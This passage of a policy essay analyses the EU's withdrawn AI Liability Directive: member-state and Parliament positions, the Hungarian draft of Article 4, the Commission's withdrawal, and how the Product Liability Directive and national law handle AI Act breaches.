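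There is a good argument for giving liability law its own category of AI systems. The AI Act classifies systems by their intended use because regulators have to decide in advance which ones need expensive checks. A court looks at harm that has already happened, so it doesn't have to make that prediction. Intended use is also a poor guide to the risks of a general-purpose model, because a single flaw can harm a student, a bank customer and a job applicant through three different products. If the right to evidence depends on intended use, the bank customer could be the only one of the three without it, which is hard to justify.

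This was a change of position for Hacker, who had argued in 2022 that general-purpose systems and foundation models should face high-risk regulation, including its liability rules, only in specific high-risk uses. His later proposal would have covered general-purpose systems whatever their use. The change was smaller than it looks, because the new category concerned liability alone and would not have made every general-purpose system high-risk under the AI Act. But a developer would still have faced the AILD's rules for uses that the Act treats as low-risk.

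The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, had already gone further. In its position paper (Fernandez, 2023), it called for strict liability for general-purpose systems and a reversed burden of proof for other high-risk ones. It argued that a fault-based regime would make it much harder for claimants to take such cases to court and provide evidence, partly because providers know so much more about their systems than claimants do.

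Under strict liability, the job applicant would not have to identify a negligent act by the developer. But a recruitment tool turns most applicants away even when it works perfectly, so the law would still have to define which rejections count as harm. Hacker made a similar distinction in 2022, when he argued that systems meant to rank and reject people, such as credit scoring, might face only rebuttable presumptions. The Parliament's next study, Bertolini's *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2025), recommended strict liability for high-risk systems, with a single responsible operator. This would have made it clearer whom to sue, but it again relied on the AI Act's high-risk category, which Hacker wanted to move beyond.

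#### Prohibited practices

The case for covering prohibited practices is the simplest. Belgium asked the Council of the European Union how victims of banned systems could be left without the directive's help. These victims could still have used the presumption of causality, which extended to AI systems of every kind. But a banned system is not high-risk in the AI Act's sense, so its victims would have had only the weaker protection meant for lower-risk AI. Under the directive, a court could have ordered a lawful credit scoring company to disclose its records, but not a company running an illegal social scoring system.

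Latvia, citing Hacker's study, wanted the governments to consider strict liability for banned systems in particular. A change to disclosure might have been more useful, because using a banned system already breaches a rule that exists largely to protect people's rights, and the victim's main difficulty would be finding out what the system did. Hogan Lovells' *The new impact assessment on the EU's AI Liability Directive proposal* went too far in suggesting that the AILD ignored human oversight as well as prohibited practices, because a provider's failure to design a system for effective oversight was one of the five breaches the directive listed.

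#### Software

Hacker's most ambitious recommendation was to replace the AILD with a regulation on liability for all software, which would apply directly in every EU country without national implementing laws. He argued that this would prevent market fragmentation and make the law clearer. It would also have matched the scope of the PLD and spared claimants from having to show that the program that harmed them counted as AI. That could matter to an applicant rejected by a scoring program, who may not know whether its rules came from machine learning or from a programmer.

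The case for extending the AILD to ordinary software is weaker than the case for including GPAI. The Commission had justified the directive by the opacity and autonomy of AI, whereas an expert can usually trace what conventional software did. Denmark opposed the extension. A wider directive would also have had a looser link to the AI Act, which requires no records for ordinary software and sets no standard that its makers could breach. Courts would have had to rely on national duties of care and on whatever records the company happened to keep.

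## The case for cutting the link or dropping the directive

Hacker wanted a larger liability law, but many governments doubted that they needed one at all. Discussions of the AILD had stopped while the Parliament and the Council finished the AI Act, according to the European Parliament's record of the file. France, which opposed the directive, said in its comments to the Council of the European Union that most governments had expressed "major reservations" about continuing on 17 May 2024, a few weeks before the AI Act was signed. Sweden also recalled that it and several other countries had questioned the need for the proposal.

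Some critics wanted to keep a directive without tying it to the AI Act's risk classes. Others wanted to wait until related laws had taken effect, or to drop the proposal.

### Risk to society and risk to one person

Hacker had argued early on that the AILD should share the AI Act's definition of AI but not its high-risk category. The AI Act gives nobody a right to damages, so it can treat risk as a matter for society as a whole. Hacker imagined a country of one million people in which an AI application seriously harms only five. The total harm may be too small to justify classing the application as high-risk, but each of the five still needs compensation.

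One of his examples was insurance. He reasoned that any risk a rational person insures against must be significant, so a liability law should treat all insurance pricing as high-risk, not only life and health insurance pricing. This argument is weaker than he thought, because a customer who overpays for car insurance is still insured. It works better where customers can't afford cover at all.

Hacker also worried that the high-risk category could become too wide. In December 2022 the Council wanted to apply the high-risk duties to almost any general-purpose system that someone could use for a high-risk purpose. If the Council had prevailed, the AILD's rules for high-risk systems would have covered these systems too, without anyone deciding that this made sense for liability. The final AI Act took a different approach.

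Belgium agreed that a liability regime should not depend on the AI Act's categories. It objected in particular to the "excessively difficult" test, which Article 4(5) applied only to lower-risk systems. Belgium told the Council of the European Union that a lower risk class does not make causation easier to prove. This is a good point, because an opaque model that prices car insurance is just as hard to explain as one that prices life insurance.

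The objection has less force against the disclosure rules in Article 3, which relied on the records that the AI Act requires for high-risk systems. A court could order the provider of a car insurance system to hand over its records, but the AI Act would not ensure that any existed.

### The Hungarian draft

Hungary chaired the negotiations in the second half of 2024 because it held the Council's rotating presidency. On 25 October it circulated a much shorter Article 4 in the Council of the EU's *Presidency Discussion Paper on the AI Liability Directive Proposal* (2024). Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *Low bar for causal link in AI-related damage claims on the table* that Hungary hoped to revive interest in the directive while France was leading an attempt to stop it.

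| Commission's Article 4 | Hungarian draft |
|---|---|
| The fault must breach a duty of care directly intended to protect against the damage | Any fault |
| The fault must be reasonably likely to have influenced the output | Deleted |
| The claimant must prove that the output caused the damage | No longer a condition of the presumption, but still necessary to win the case |
| Lists of AI Act breaches for providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Deleted |
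| No presumption for high-risk systems if the claimant could reasonably prove the link | Deleted |
| Presumption for other systems only if proof is excessively difficult | Deleted |
| Presumption against private users only in certain cases | Each country may exempt private users |

Under the simple rule that remained, if the claimant proved the defendant's fault, or the court presumed it because the defendant defied a disclosure order, the court would presume that the fault had led to the AI system's output. The defendant could still rebut this presumption.

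The car insurance customer from the earlier example would have gained the most. If she proved the provider had been negligent, she would have had the presumption without first convincing the court that her case was excessively difficult. The life insurance customer could also have relied on faults outside the five listed breaches, such as poor risk management, and the provider could not have ended the presumption by handing over its training data and telling her to hire an expert.

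But Hungary's draft may have gone too far. It removed both of the conditions that the Commission had used to exclude breaches unrelated to the harm. Read literally, it would have required a provider that forgot to file a document to prove that the omission had not affected the output. This would usually be easy to prove, but it is an odd requirement.

The draft also cut only part of the link to the AI Act. The AILD would still have taken its definitions from the Act. Hungary asked the governments questions about Article 3 but did not rewrite it, so the car insurance customer would still have had no right to disclosure. One question was whether the AI Act's public database was enough by itself to identify the liable person. France thought the database would help, since it lists the names and contact details of those responsible for registering a system. A claimant could use it to find out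 whom to sue, but not what the company did wrong.

AI Act breaches would still have mattered if the lists had been deleted. National law would have decided what counted as fault, and in Belgium breaking a legal rule is in principle enough. A breach of the AI Act could therefore have triggered the presumption there, while courts elsewhere might have treated it only as evidence of carelessness.

Denmark wanted to limit the AILD to high-risk systems. It argued in comments to the Council of the European Union that this would respect the AI Act's risk-based approach and reduce the overlap with the PLD. It feared that if the presumption covered every AI system, the makers of lower-risk systems would feel pressure to pay for safeguards that the AI Act requires only of high-risk ones.

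The Commission's text would not have required those safeguards, because a claimant would still have had to prove a breach of some other duty. But a cautious company might have adopted them anyway, especially if it expected courts to treat the AI Act as a general guide to good practice. Avoiding this would have left the car insurance customer with no help from the directive.

### Why most governments were unconvinced

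The 14 governments that sent comments in October 2024 disagreed about much more than risk classes. The table shows what ten of them wanted.

| Government | Main position |
|---|---|
| France | Do not resume negotiations |
| Sweden | Remove the presumption of causality and the new disclosure rules |
| Finland | No disclosure before a lawsuit; simplify the presumption |
| Denmark | Cover high-risk systems only |
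| Italy | Keep the presumption only if it does not become strict liability in disguise |
| Austria | A presumption is acceptable, but the directive may add little to the PLD |
| Czechia | Hard to judge without experience of real cases; simplify Article 4 |
| Netherlands | Work through concrete cases first, then simplify the text |
| Lithuania | Keep the presumption, with fewer conditions |
| Croatia | Accept the presumption |

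Most of these governments complained that Article 4 was too complicated. Hungary's draft addressed that complaint, but it could not satisfy the governments that saw no need for the directive.

France argued that its law had already adapted to new technologies. French courts can order the disclosure of evidence before a lawsuit and can presume a causal link, and some victims will be able to claim under the Product Liability Directive without proving fault. France therefore wanted new legislation only for clearly identified problems. Czechia, whose law already makes some businesses liable without fault, went further and feared that special rules on fault for AI would distract victims from these better options.

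These arguments are reasonable for French and Czech law, but they do not hold for the whole EU. Austria told the Council that its law generally does not allow claimants to collect evidence before they sue, and Belgium said it has no procedure for this. In Finland, a victim who sues the wrong company must pay that company's legal costs and cannot recover them later from the right one. An order for disclosure before a lawsuit could have substantially helped victims there, although Finland strongly opposed the idea.

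The governments discussed Hungary's paper on 11 November 2024. A large share of them saw no added value in the directive, according to *EU countries voice opposition to draft European AI Liability Directive* (Bertuzzi, 2024). France, Italy and Denmark were the most vocal opponents. Italy and Denmark had taken a softer line in writing a few weeks earlier, when both suggested changes to the text. Some governments asked whether it would be better to wait until overlapping laws applied.

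### Opposition in the Parliament

The Parliament was also divided. Its Committee on Legal Affairs was responsible for the file, with the German conservative Axel Voss as rapporteur, the member who drafts the Parliament's position. The Polish conservative Kosma Złotowski drafted the opinion that the internal market committee had to give.

Złotowski proposed rejecting the directive. At a debate on 28 January 2025, described in Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*, he said the EU should first look at the full effect of the PLD. The German liberal Svenja Hahn said there was "no known case" that existing law would not cover. The Social Democrats and the radical left supported the directive.

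Hahn's claim is true in a narrow sense, since the AILD would only have helped people prove claims they already had. But the absence of known cases does not show that people could prove those claims without the directive. There may be no problem, or people with weak evidence may not sue.

Voss answered that companies already faced 27 different liability laws and that the directive could bring them together. But he said he would consider dropping the proposal if it could not add value for businesses, consumers or governments. He planned to publish a draft report in June 2025, with a vote of the full Parliament in February 2026.

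### The withdrawal

Before the report came out, the Commission announced in its 2025 work programme, adopted on 11 February, that it would withdraw the AILD because there was "no foreseeable agreement". According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the Commission added that it would assess whether to make another proposal or choose a different approach. Poland, which had taken over the Council presidency in January, had expressed interest in continuing the work.

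Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, defended the decision to drop the directive before the Committee on Legal Affairs in April. She argued that it would not have created uniform rules because governments would have implemented it in different ways. She also said that the EU needed to "fully implement the AI Act" and simplify its existing digital rules before proposing new ones, according to Kroet in *EU Tech Commissioner defends scrapping of AI Liability rules*.

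Her first argument makes a stronger case for replacing the directive with a regulation, as Hacker had recommended, than for having no law. The second is a better reason to wait, since nobody could know how courts would treat breaches of duties that did not yet apply. But waiting also ties any new liability law to the AI Act's timetable, which has since slipped.

Voss suspected a different motive and told the IAPP that the Commission had given in to lobbying by large technology companies. The industry did want this outcome. The trade association CCIA Europe welcomed the decision, and Hahn had said that many of the stakeholders she met were asking for withdrawal. The decision also fitted the Commission's new emphasis on cutting red tape. But the stated reason was credible without any lobbying, at least for the Council, where opposition had been on record for months. It was less obvious for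 the Parliament, which had not yet voted.

Voss also rejected the idea that the AI Act, which only tries to prevent harm, made the directive unnecessary. He and Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, asked the Commission to include an updated directive in its next package to simplify digital law, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei want European Commission to resurrect AI*. The Green member Sergey Lagodinsky complained that the Commission should have consulted the Parliament and the Council first.

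Kai Zenner, who advises Voss in the European Parliament, made a longer case in an interview with the law firm Simmons & Simmons in June 2025. He said that liability rules would not require companies to change how they design AI, although they would probably need insurance. This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's hope that liability would encourage companies to comply with the AI Act. He is more persuasive about small companies. Large technology firms can pass liability on to smaller businesses that build on their systems, and he proposed to stop this by making companies along the supply chain share liability and by banning unfair contract terms.

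The AILD contained neither measure, so Zenner was arguing for a more ambitious law. His estimate that reform could add up to €498.3 billion to the EU economy by 2030 also assumed broader reform than the AILD. It comes from a Parliament study of an overhaul of civil liability and is hundreds of times larger than the Commission's estimate for the AILD.

The internal market committee published its opinion in May 2025, after the announcement, and called the directive premature and unnecessary. The formal withdrawal appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 6 October 2025.

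### Did the AI Act's timing kill the AILD?

The AI Act clearly delayed the AILD, and it gave opponents a reason for further delay, as Virkkunen's argument shows.

It is harder to say whether the directive would have passed without this delay. The PLD, which the Commission proposed on the same day, became law in October 2024, so the EU was able to agree on AI liability in that period. By the time talks on the AILD resumed, opponents could point to a nearly finished PLD and ask to see how it worked first. An AILD without links to the AI Act might have avoided this objection by moving as fast as the PLD.

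But the comparison is imperfect, because the PLD updated a law that every EU country had applied for decades, while the AILD interfered with national rules on evidence. Sweden objected to the presumption because Swedish courts can weigh evidence as they see fit, and Finland objected to disclosure before a lawsuit. Neither objection was related to the AI Act, and both would probably have come up in 2023 too.

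### The postponed duties

In July 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the background included late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The National Law Review reported that the amendment took effect on 27 July, less than a week before the rules for listed uses were due to apply. Those rules now start in December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products start in August 2028.

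The delay covers the first three sections of the AI Act's chapter on high-risk systems, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. These sections contain every duty that Article 4 of the AILD listed for providers and deployers, from the quality of training data to monitoring.

If the EU had adopted the AILD together with the PLD in 2024, national courts would have started to apply it around the end of 2026, because the proposal gave governments two years to implement it. None of the listed duties would have applied by then. A claimant suing the provider of a high-risk system might therefore have had no breach to rely on, while someone harmed by a lower-risk system could still have relied on other duties of care. A court might have avoided this result by deciding that the list restricted only claims against providers already "subject to the requirements" of the AI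 Act. The Hungarian draft would not have had this problem, because it contained no list.

The delay would have mattered much less on the Parliament's timetable, which set the vote for February 2026. With two years for implementation after that, the AILD could hardly have applied before 2028.

### What a breach of the AI Act can still do

The PLD now offers the clearest route from a breach of the AI Act to compensation. Under Article 10 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the final text of the PLD, a court must presume a product is defective if it does not comply with mandatory safety requirements "intended to protect against the risk of the damage" that the victim suffered. The article does not mention the AI Act, but the Act's rules on accuracy and robustness fit this description well when an AI system injures someone.

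For the parents of the child hit by the cleaning robot, this could be more useful than the AILD would have been. If they proved that the robot's vision system was less accurate than the AI Act requires, the court would presume a defect. It would also presume that the defect caused the injury if the injury was of a kind typically consistent with that defect, as a collision with a pram would be for a robot with poor vision. The AILD would have presumed only the link between the fault and the robot's decision to keep moving.

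The PLD also has no risk classes, much as Belgium wanted for the AILD. Claimants can ask for evidence about any product once they have sued and shown that their claim is plausible. If the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product is defective, though the defendant can rebut this presumption.

The new PLD covers only products that reach the market or enter service from 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive continues to govern older ones. The high-risk requirements for the robot do not apply until August 2028, more than a year and a half later. If its maker sells it in early 2027, the parents can use the new PLD but cannot show a breach of those requirements. Until they apply, the parents would have to rely on other safety rules, an obvious malfunction, or the general test of what safety people are entitled to expect.

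The insurance customers and the rejected job applicant remain outside the PLD, which does not cover their kind of loss. They still have their claims under national law, which the PLD leaves intact. Whether a breach of the AI Act helps them depends on where they live:

- **Belgium.** The breach would in principle be a fault in itself, but the claimant has no procedure for obtaining evidence before she sues.
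- **Croatia.** The law already presumes a lack of due care, so a breach may add little. The claimant normally has to prove causation.
- **Sweden.** Courts can order the disclosure of documents and weigh a breach freely along with the other evidence.

These summaries come from the governments' own comments to the Council of the European Union, and no court has yet had to apply the rules they describe to the high-risk duties. The lawyer Peter Craddock told the IAPP that differences between national laws do not usually lead to very different outcomes. That may be true of ordinary claims, but access to evidence could matter more when the claimant cannot see how the AI system works.

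Some AI Act duties can already support a fault claim. The bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025, and the 2026 amendment adds a ban on systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent. The European Union specified that the new ban does not affect individuals' remedies under national law. A victim could therefore argue that the provider of such a system broke a rule meant to protect her, though EU law would not help her prove it.

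### Calls for a new proposal

The Commission has not proposed a replacement. It was still defending the withdrawal in October 2026, after members of the Parliament had called for the directive's revival, according to Soares (2026) in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the groups that usually support the Commission disagreed among themselves about bringing liability rules back.

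The debate now also covers harms that few people discussed in 2022. Recent incidents with AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, have raised the question of who is responsible when a system causes damage during testing, before its developer sells it. Benifei discussed the case for new rules with Jahangir in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026). The PLD may not help in such cases, because a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves it had neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. The victim would then need to prove fault under national law.
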